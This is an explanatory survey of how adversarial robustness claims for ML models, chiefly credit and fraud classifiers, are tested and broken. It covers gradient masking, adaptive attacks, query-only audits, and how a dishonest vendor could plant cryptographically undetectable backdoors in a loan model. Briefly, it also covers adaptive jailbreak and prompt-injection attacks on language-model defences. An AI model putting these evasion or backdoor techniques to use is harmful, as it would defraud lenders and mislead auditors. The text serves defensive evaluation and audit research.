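### When the gradient is useless

A gradient attack can fail on a model that is easy to fool. Suppose a lender's software rounds income to the nearest 1,000 before scoring it. Raising a stated income from 41,200 to 41,201 doesn't change the score, so the gradient for income is zero and PGD doesn't change that field. But an applicant who states 43,000 still gets a better score. Researchers call this *gradient masking*.

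*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) measured how common masked gradients were among nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood an attacker with full access, but none gave a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Some contained a component like the rounding above, some added randomness, and some ran such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

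When a component had no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the real component to get the output but computed the gradient as if a smooth approximation stood in its place. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the original papers recommended adding. The two defences without masked gradients both used a form of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the original claims, and the other kept 15%.

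Masking can also arise unintentionally. Croce and Hein point out that the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence approaches 100%. If the correct class's raw score is 200 above the only alternative, a computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. Dividing all the raw scores by 100 leaves every decision unchanged but reduces the gap to 2 and the probability to 0.88, which makes the gradient usable again. This kind of rescaling was enough to make PGD effective against one published image model.

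To avoid the problem, Croce and Hein proposed a loss that compares raw scores with each other. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by 100 now has no effect on the loss, because the factor cancels. But the calculation needs a third score, which a model that only approves or rejects doesn't have, so a credit tester cannot use this loss as it stands.

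A tester can look for signs of gradient masking. An attacker with full access to the model can do everything that an attacker limited to queries can do, so a query attack that beats a gradient attack suggests that the gradient is misleading. It is also suspicious if a single-step attack works better than one with many steps, if random sampling finds failures that PGD missed, or if a larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker. With no limit, an attack should succeed every time.

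### The CLEVER score

The CLEVER score was proposed as a way around the weakness of attacks. Introduced by Weng, Zhang and colleagues in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), it estimates how far away the nearest adversarial example is without searching for one. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 2, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 for each unit of distance. Then no change smaller than $2/5=0.4$ can alter the output. The true maximum rate is very hard to calculate for a deep network, so CLEVER samples gradients around the input and estimates the maximum from the steepest ones. It does this with extreme value statistics, which engineers also use to predict the worst flood in a century.

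The same year, Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving it. In the rounding example, the output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sampled gradients would therefore be zero, and the score would be enormous even if the next step were very close. CLEVER thus gives misleading results on the same models that gradient attacks do. A high score may be a reason to expect robustness, but unlike a proof, it doesn't guarantee a minimum robust accuracy.

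### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

After 2018, researchers largely accepted that a defence needs to be tested with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular model and defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from the main conferences and got past every one, although almost all had passed such tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

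The largest reversal involved k-Winners-Take-All, a network design that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which signals are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves nearby. The original paper reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training, using attacks of 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues ran a 100-step attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the input at each step, or two million gradients per image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so the design had destroyed robustness that the training could provide.

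Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, tried to detect attacks instead of resisting them. It added noise to each input and rejected those whose scores shifted in an unusual way, on the theory that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary inputs. Its paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues built examples whose raw scores matched those of a genuine image from another class. The simpler version of the detector then caught 17% of them, and the more elaborate version caught 10%. When they also optimised the examples to account for the effect of the noise, the detector caught none, while rejecting some genuine images by mistake. The defence had relied on patterns specific to existing attacks, and any fraud filter that a bank has tuned on past attempts could have the same weakness.

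In a third case, the attack needed almost no skill. The classifier used so much internal randomness that it misread an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. At a 5% error rate, twenty tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one error. A lender with a randomised model would face the same problem if it let applicants reapply freely.

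Tramèr and colleagues stress that some of the ideas behind these defences may still have merit. They criticise the evidence that the defences work. Researchers tend to test a new defence by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without asking what would break the new one.

### A checklist and a standard attack

Carlini and colleagues had already collected the common mistakes into a checklist in 2019. Its main demands are:

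- State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Attack the whole system, including any filters, with an attack adapted to it.
- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs as well, along with any genuine inputs that the system rejects.
- Check that doubling the number of steps doesn't find more failures, and that a large enough limit reduces the model to guessing.
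- Try attacks of different kinds, including query, transfer and random-noise attacks, and don't test only with the attack used in training.
- Release the code and the trained model so that others can attack them.

They also ask testers to combine attacks case by case. If two attacks each break 30 of 100 cases, with 10 in common, together they break 50. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%, but reporting either attack alone would give 70%.

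Carlini and colleagues warn that a worthless defence could satisfy every item on the list, and that one of the strongest defences of the time, a form of adversarial training, did not. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the list could report misleading results, partly because testers still had to tune each attack by hand.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack needs no tuning. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. For 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest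 possible. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' view, published a few weeks earlier, that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack exposes careless claims with little effort, but a defence that withstands it still needs to be tested with an attack designed for that defence.

Both the checklist and AutoAttack remain in use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist as its reason for running AutoAttack.

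### RobustBench and its present figures

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack, with fixed datasets, fixed limits and downloadable models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard also lists the lower robust accuracy when a different attack has found one.

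*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and attack limit. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

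| Dataset and limit | Most robust model: unaltered (%) | Most robust model: attacked (%) | Best ordinary model: unaltered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 99.50 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 |

After more than a decade of research on a ten-class problem, small changes still defeat the best listed model on about a quarter of the images, and its 75.28% accuracy under attack is only an upper bound. Making a model robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy. Part of the gap between the last column and the first is because the best ordinary models use different designs. But where Bunzel could compare models with exactly the same design, robustness still lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset.

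The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so researchers may have done better since. In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues claimed 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8/255 in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, using a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. That is higher than any figure on the leaderboard, but they say the two results aren't directly comparable, because the network starts from random internal states and they had to test it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models.

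History also gives reason for caution, because randomness and internal dynamics are two of the features that produced masked gradients in 2018. Habibi and colleagues checked for masking with Square Attack, stronger PGD runs and transfer attacks, but the transfer attacks are a weak test because they came from a standard network of a very different design. Robustness also collapses when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two, although accuracy on unaltered images improves. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional version is harder to fool or only harder to attack with gradients. An attack designed for this network by someone else would be the best way to find out.

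None of these datasets contains loans, patients or exam scripts. A bank can use RobustBench's method, but the benchmark's scores don't measure how robust the bank's own model is.

### Whether queries are enough

An outside examiner often has only query access to a model. Comparing query attacks with AutoAttack on the same models shows what such an examiner would miss. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) makes this comparison on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two adversarially trained models, the older ResNet50 and the much larger and more robust Swin-L.

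| Attack | ResNet50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, mostly full access | 43.84 | 25.98 |
| Square Attack, scores | 16.05 | 8.65 |
| SignFlip, labels | 4.29 | 1.65 |
| Best pure transfer attack, ordinary substitute | 2.92 | 1.14 |

For all seven models on which Djilani and colleagues report results for both attacks, Square Attack succeeded 32% to 41% as often as AutoAttack. An examiner who used only Square Attack on Swin-L would report that 9% of attacks succeed, when at least 26% can. An examiner who used only the model's predicted labels, or attacks developed on an ordinary substitute model, would find almost no successful attacks.

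The lower success rates of query-only attacks depend heavily on the attacker's choices, which makes them hard to rely on even if real attackers have only queries too. BASES, an attack that combines several substitute models with queries, succeeded against Swin-L 1.26% of the time when the substitutes were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes, it succeeded 12.55% of the time, more than Square Attack. Against an undefended model, ordinary substitutes worked better, by 35 points on average. Published robust models are therefore useful to attackers, and a low success rate for transfer attacks may only mean that the tester picked the wrong substitute. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

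AutoAttack rankings don't reliably predict robustness to transfer attacks either. The model ranked second on the ImageNet leaderboard in this study combines a robust network with an ordinary one. Several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with plain adversarial training, probably because the ordinary network resembled the substitute models used to craft the attacks.

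Attacks on tabular data should need fewer queries than attacks on images, because a record has tens of fields and an image has thousands of pixels. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) tests a label-only attack that ranks fields by their influence on the output, changes the influential ones until the label flips, and then moves the record back as close to the original as it can. On a credit approval dataset, it succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against each of eight models, including XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression. It succeeded 95.73% of the time against a decision tree, compared with 32% for an earlier query attack by Agarwal and Ratha on the same data, although the two trees were not the same model.

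These figures probably overstate the danger. Kazoom and colleagues report the success rates without stating a limit on how far an attack could change an application. Without a limit, an attack can always succeed by turning a rejected application into a copy of an approved one. They also count iterations, at most ten, rather than queries. Each iteration can take several queries, and ranking the fields takes further queries.

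On two of the other datasets, where the task is to predict which way a balance tips or who has won a game of noughts and crosses, altering an input can also change the right answer, so some of the 100% success rates may include correct outputs counted as failures. The attack does show that labels alone can be enough to flip a credit model's decisions, but it is unclear how easily a real applicant could do this.

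A failure found through queries is as real as any other. But finding no failures with queries is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none with gradient attacks, at least for neural networks, so a developer who has the parameters has no good reason to leave gradient attacks out. Tree ensembles have no gradients, so queries are the natural starting point, and full access to the model helps mainly by making exact search and proof possible. There are separate mathematical results on how much any number of queries can establish in principle.

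### Automated attackers and language models

Adaptive attacks will remain scarce and expensive if they depend on expert judgement. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* automated part of the work by letting a program choose and combine existing attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues went further in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can break published defences using their papers and code. Their best agent broke 75% of simplified defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones, whose research code was much messier. Those figures come from models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current agents could do. If agents become good at this, both banks and fraud rings could afford to run an adaptive attack on every new version of a model.

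Defences for language models are harder to test than any discussed so far. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the research has moved from small, well-defined problems to vague ones. For an image classifier, the permitted changes are defined by distance from the original image, and an error is a wrong label. For a chatbot, an attacker can write almost anything, and people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Gradients are also less helpful because text changes by whole words rather than in small steps.

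Overclaiming about robustness has recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against prompts that make a language model break its rules or follow instructions hidden in a document. The original papers on most of these defences reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. This matters for any institution that lets a language model read text from people who could gain by manipulating the model, such as students whose essays it grades.

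### The case for testing, and its limit

The best argument for testing by attack is its record. It has exposed false claims that reviewers at the leading conferences had accepted, and it showed that adversarial training held up when most other defences did not. It also needs no theory of how a model works and no simplifying assumptions about its design, so a tester can apply it to a ten-tree forest or to the largest neural network, and every failure it finds is real. Proof methods are much more limited on large networks, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best defences without proofs often appeared far more robust than those with proofs.

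The weakness of this method is that an attack may fail because the search was poor rather than because the model is robust. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A well-guided attack does far better, but there is no general way to calculate the chance that it has missed something. The thirteen defences had passed attacks that their developers considered strong.

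When the set of permitted changes is small, a tester can try all of them. If a fraudster can change three fields with ten possible values each, there are 1,000 versions of a transaction, and checking them all proves whether the model is robust for that transaction. With ten fields of twenty values each, there are about ten trillion versions, and checking a single transaction at a million queries per second would take almost four months.

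## What can be learned from queries alone

When the permitted set $U(x)$ is too large to test in full, an examiner who can only query the model has to infer how it behaves on untested inputs. How much they can infer depends on what else they know about the model.

### Random sampling

Suppose an examiner submits a million random members of $U(x)$ and sees no wrong output. If the model is wrong on a share $p$ of the set, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3 in a million. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on at most about 3 in a million members.

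Random testing gives good evidence about random errors, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works. If one input in a billion fails, as in Carlini and colleagues' example, a million random queries would almost certainly miss the failure, and the examiner would need about three billion for a 95% chance of finding it.

Failing regions can easily be this small when records have many fields. If an attack works only when each of ten fields lies in a particular tenth of its range, the failing region is one ten-billionth of the set. An attacker who can see the model's scores may be able to approach that region one field at a time, but a random sample must fall in the right range for all ten fields at once.

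Sampling works much better for estimating averages. Querying any model once on each of about 18,400 labelled cases is enough to estimate its ordinary error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Ashtiani and colleagues asked when an examiner can estimate robust loss in a similar way.

### Certifying a model of a known type

In their theory, the examiner knows what type of model is under test, for instance that it is linear, but not which model of that type it is. The possible models form a class $H$. The class is *certifiable* for a given $U$ if some query algorithm $A$ can take a random sample of cases $S$ and produce an estimate that satisfies

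$$|A(S,h)-L^{U}(h)|<\varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L^{U}(h)$ is the expected robust loss of the model $h$. The number of cases and queries may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but the same budget has to work for every model in the class and every population of cases.

A linear classifier with two features approves everything on one side of a straight line. If the attacker can change the features by a total of at most 1, $U(x)$ is a diamond around $x$. The examiner queries $x$ and the diamond's four corners. If all five outputs agree, the whole diamond gets the same output, because when the four corners are on one side of a line, so is everything between them. If the outputs differ, some permitted change flips the decision. At five queries per case, about 740 labelled cases, or 3,700 queries, are enough to estimate the robust loss to within five percentage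 points with 95% confidence.

If the attacker can move $x$ by a straight-line distance of at most 1, $U(x)$ is a disc, and Ashtiani and colleagues show that this case is not certifiable. Even if the examiner queries 100 evenly spaced points on the rim, a line can pass between two neighbouring points and cut off a sliver of the disc about 0.0005 deep. More queries make the possible sliver thinner but never rule it out.

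The proof uses an imagined opponent who answers the queries without choosing a line in advance. After any finite number of answers, at least one line that cuts the disc and one that misses it still fit everything the examiner has seen, so the opponent can pick whichever line makes the examiner's verdict wrong. The proof covers only examiners who don't choose queries at random, but randomness is unlikely to help, because a line that barely cuts the disc and one that barely misses it will produce the same answers to almost any fixed number of queries.

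Full access removes this problem, because the largest possible change in a linear score can be calculated from its weights. For a disc, that change is the radius times the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

An examiner without the weights can get around the problem by accepting a small tolerance. Let $V(x)$ be a slightly larger disc, with radius $1+\gamma$. The examiner then only has to report a figure between the robust loss for $U$ and the robust loss for $V$, give or take $\varepsilon$. Querying $x$ and the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles is enough. The polygon needs 23 corners for a tolerance of 1%, and 223 for 0.01%. Since no lender knows to within 1% how much applicants will exaggerate, this tolerance makes almost no difference in practice.

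However, tolerance doesn't help with every class. Ashtiani and colleagues consider the class of models that output 1 at a single point of the plane and 0 everywhere else. The usual measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so it is very easy to learn. But it is impossible to certify, because the special point could always be somewhere the examiner has not queried, either inside $U(x)$ or outside $V(x)$.

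### Witness sets

The successful examples all use what Ashtiani and colleagues call a *witness set*, a set of points whose outputs determine, for every model in the class, whether any permitted change to $x$ flips the decision. For linear classifiers and the diamond, the witness set consists of $x$ and the four corners.

They also give a condition under which a finite witness set exists. Among the parts of $U(x)$ that some model in the class could separate from $x$, there must be a finite number of smallest parts such that every other part contains at least one of them. The examiner can then query one point from each smallest part. For the diamond, any line that cuts off part of the set also cuts off at least one corner. The disc has no such finite list, since a line can cut off a sliver anywhere on the rim. In the single-point class, every point of $U(x)$ is a separate part.

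The same idea applies to tree ensembles if the examiner knows the values at which the trees split each field. The model's output is constant between splits, so one query per combination of intervals is enough. Three fields with five splits each give 216 combinations per applicant, which is easy to check, but ten such fields give about 60 million.

Knowing the model's class is a strong assumption for an outsider. Ashtiani and colleagues treat the model's supplier as untrusted, but their examiner still has to know what kind of model the supplier delivered. Suppose the supplier sells a linear scorecard with a hidden exception that approves anyone who states an income of exactly 41,317. Five queries per case would almost certainly miss the exception, and the examiner would certify a model that the supplier can exploit.

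An examiner has no small witness set for a deep network of unknown design. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

The examiner could assume a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose that moving every field by at most some amount changes the score by at most five times that amount. If a record's score clears the threshold by 0.2, the output is then guaranteed to be the same for every record within 0.04 of it in each field. If an attacker can move each field by up to 0.1 in either direction, covering the permitted set takes three queries for one field, nine for two and about 23 trillion for 28, even if every score clears the threshold by 0.2. The examiner also can't establish the limit through queries, because the score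 might change abruptly between the points tested.

### Attacks with guarantees

An attack that always found an adversarial example when one existed could also be used to certify robustness, because its failure would prove that there was none. Ashtiani and colleagues call such an attack a perfect adversary. If it chooses all its queries in advance, those queries form a witness set.

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect the number of queries such attacks need with the difficulty of training robust models. If a perfect adversary needs only a fixed number of queries per case, all within the permitted sets, then learning a robust model does not take many more examples than ordinary learning. The theorem also requires that some model in the class has zero robust loss, and that the class meets a technical condition on how compactly it can summarise data. Under these conditions, if robust learning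 needs far more data, no such adversary exists. The researchers therefore suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may matter less against attackers with limited queries. This offers little reassurance if an attacker obtains the parameters or already knows where the weakness is.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, a preprint, prove a guarantee for a query-only attack on neural networks. The attack first trains a copy of the target on the target's outputs for 300 inputs, including $x$ itself and others close to it. It then repeats these steps:

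1. Use gradients to find a permitted change that fools the copy.
2. Submit the altered input to the target, and stop if it fools the target too.
3. Otherwise, add the input and the target's answer to the training data, narrow the search to a smaller region around that input, and retrain the copy.

Let $r$ be the initial limit on changes, and let $t$, a number below 1, be the factor that shrinks the search region. The guarantee is that the attack succeeds by the first round $k$ for which

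$$t^{k}\le\frac{m}{r\,g}.$$

Here $g$ is the greatest rate at which the copy's scores can change, and $m$ is half the copy's minimum lead over the second-placed label. The proof assumes that the gradients stay below $g$ in every round, that the copy gives the target's label with at least this lead on every stored input, and that the attack on the copy always succeeds.

The result depends mostly on the last of these assumptions. Suppose the target gives the right output on all of $U(x)$. The copy must then give the right output, with a clear lead, at every altered input it has stored. Once the search region is small enough, the copy's output cannot change within it, so the attack on the copy must fail. The three assumptions can therefore all hold only if the target has an adversarial example. If the attack fails in practice, the examiner cannot tell whether the target is robust or one of the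 other assumptions was false.

The guarantee can also require many rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov use $t=0.99$ and $r=0.125$. If $m$ were 0.1 and $g$ were 10, the guarantee would take effect only after 252 rounds. Their ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries and used 300 of them for the initial training data, leaving at most 200 rounds.

The attack succeeded on all 100 test images in every experiment, but HopSkipJump, which has no such guarantee, succeeded on at least 99. The new attack's main advantage was that it made smaller changes. For a ResNet-50 network that returned only labels, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 to 0.551 for the rival attacks. That average is still nearly ten times the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet, and it exceeds the experiment's stated initial limit of 0.125. The target models also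 had no adversarial training, so the results provide little information about the models that a cautious buyer would choose.

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a different kind of guarantee, a minimum probability that an input drawn from a chosen random distribution will fool the model. Sampling works well here because the attacker can look for a region where failures are common. If 1,000 random inputs from that region all fool the model, the attacker can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of such inputs will.

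### Planted triggers

Honest training is unlikely to produce the single-point models, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can give any model a similar weakness. In the paper's example, a bank pays a firm called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. Snoogle keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle can then sell this service to applicants.

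The first construction uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, a secret key produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key checks signatures. The dishonest trainer adds a checking routine to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's output. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the routine almost never changes the model's output on them.

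The proof assumes that *one-way functions*, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography relies on it. If they do, no efficient program that can only query the model will find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For example, if one pattern in $2^{128}$ activates the trigger, trying every pattern at a billion queries per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

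Reading the parameters doesn't help anyone activate this trigger without the key, but it may reveal that the model contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help either, because each message needs its own signature. Further training may not remove the trigger, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that gradient training leaves it unchanged.

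Two other constructions can stay hidden from an examiner with full access, but only in particular kinds of network. One kind, random Fourier features, passes the input through a layer of randomly weighted cosines and trains only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. This key is easier to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the alteration can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

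| Models it works for | What the examiner can have without detecting it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Queries, parameters and training data | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) are hard in the worst case |
| Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Queries, parameters and training data | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network of links (planted clique) is hard on average |

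These results mean that even if someone invented a training method that always produced perfectly robust models, a dishonest trainer could still give a buyer a model that passed every efficient query test yet had an adversarial example near every input.

For the two kinds of network in which a trigger stays hidden even from someone with full access, the results also limit what can be proved about robustness. A sound proof method never certifies a network with a trigger, because the adversarial examples exist. If an efficient method regularly certified honestly trained networks of the same kind, its results would distinguish them from networks with triggers, and the assumptions rule that out. So no efficient method can regularly certify the honestly trained networks against changes as large as the trigger needs. Most networks in use have all their layers trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues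 leave open whether triggers this well hidden would survive that training.

### What the triggers mean for honest models

None of this suggests that an honestly trained model contains a trigger. Its adversarial examples are accidental, and attacks find many of them because anyone who looks can. A model that withstands a strong query attack is therefore less likely to have the usual weaknesses, but the result is almost no evidence of whether the vendor has planted a trigger. A bank that trains its own models has much less reason to worry about planted triggers than one that buys its models.

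The signature construction also requires an input with too many possible values for an examiner to try them all. A form with four numeric fields and three free digits in each allows a trillion combinations, which an examiner could exhaust in under twelve days at a million queries per second. An image or an essay allows far more. For a short form, the bank can reduce the number further by rounding amounts before they reach the model, probably with little loss of accuracy.

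### Later results and defences

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* left open whether triggers can stay hidden in every kind of model from someone with full access to it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses this question, assuming that honest trainers also obfuscate their models, scrambling the code to hide how it works. A buyer could avoid that situation by refusing obfuscated models.

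Triggers planted by corrupting the training data may be easier to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues thought existing statistical tests would probably expose them, and the title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) draws a similar distinction.

Another approach is to remove triggers without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this with queries alone, using methods related to an old technique for checking programs. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$ with no constant term, the user can find $f(x)$ by picking a random $r$, querying the model at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracting the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is random, so it almost never contains the trigger, even if $x$ does.

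The trick works only because the user knows something about the correct answers. The strongest version in *Oblivious Defense* removes all triggers, but it requires the true labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that a few large wave patterns can describe. Other versions clean only the inputs of interest and are more efficient. It is unclear whether loan repayment comes close to meeting such conditions. Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of the input, also needs only queries, but it alters the deployed system and protects only against triggers that change the input by a small enough amount.

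A buyer can also require proof that the vendor ran the agreed training procedure. Cryptographic methods can provide this, though they add considerably to the vendor's work. Because a trainer can hide a trigger in the random starting weights alone, the proof has to cover the random numbers too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply them, or that several parties could generate them together. This approach works if the vendor provides only computing power, but is much harder if the buyer is paying for the vendor's expertise in designing the procedure.

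### How much access auditors should have

According to Casper and colleagues, the outside audits of leading AI systems that were publicly known in early 2024 relied mainly on queries, which they argue is not enough. They are mainly concerned with large generative models, but several of their arguments apply equally to a credit model.

Many query attacks are slower imitations of gradient attacks, which fits the gap that Djilani and colleagues found between Square Attack and AutoAttack. An auditor limited to queries also can't test a model separately from the filters around it, so a weak model behind a good filter may look robust until someone gets past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

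Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With this access, someone auditing a fraud model could see which attacks the developer has already tried. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state in every audit what access they had, so readers can judge how much weight to give a clean result.

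The case for full access is strongest when the goal is to find failures. Full access doesn't by itself prove that there are none, and an auditor who had every parameter would still miss the triggers hidden in random weights. Records of how the vendor trained the model, including the source of its random numbers, may be more useful against a dishonest vendor than the parameters.

Developers also have reasons to limit access. Parameters can be valuable trade secrets, and a leak would give attackers the gradients that make attacks more effective. A bank whose fraud model leaked might have to replace it. Close inspection also requires paying specialist auditors and staff to help them. Queries have the advantage of testing the system that customers use, including any filters and rounding.

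In 2021, Google told European legislators that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Even if it were true of source code, auditors might still need parameters and gradients, which contain most of the information in a learned model.

Casper and colleagues describe three ways to give auditors more access without handing over the model:

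- *Remote access.* Auditors run gradient attacks and other tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They could first develop the tests on a mock version of the model.
- *Secure rooms.* Auditors work with the full model at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
- *Legal duties.* Confidentiality agreements and independence rules bind the auditors, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think this could make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

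Remote access is the least developed of these, because the answers can reveal the model. For a linear scorecard, a single gradient reveals all the weights up to a common scale, so the interface would protect almost nothing. A large network is harder to reconstruct, but some combinations of internal values could still reveal its parameters. Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to particular requests, with someone else deciding whether to allow them. They say that designing an interface that is both safe and flexible enough for a rigorous audit remains an open problem.

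## Mathematical proofs of robustness

An examiner who has a model's parameters can prove that it is robust on an input without understanding why it gives the output it does. A trained network is a long list of multiplications, additions and comparisons. The examiner carries out these steps on ranges of values instead of single values, which doesn't require knowing what any step means.

### Bounding a very small network

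Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a score $s$:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1+0.1),\qquad s=h_1+h_2.$$

The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive signal and output zero otherwise. The lender approves scores of 0.35 or more, so it rejects an applicant with $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.4$, who scores 0.1. The applicant can change each input by up to 0.1.

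*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

- $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5.
- $x_1-x_2$ lies between $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ and $0.6-0.3=0.3$, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.3.
- $x_2-x_1+0.1$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2.
- The score therefore lies between 0 and 0.5.

This would prove that no permitted change gets the applicant approved if the cutoff were 0.6, but with a cutoff of 0.35 it doesn't show whether such a change exists. The range is too wide because IBP adds the maxima of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which can't occur together. $h_1$ reaches 0.3 only when $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, while $h_2$ reaches 0.2 only when $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer.

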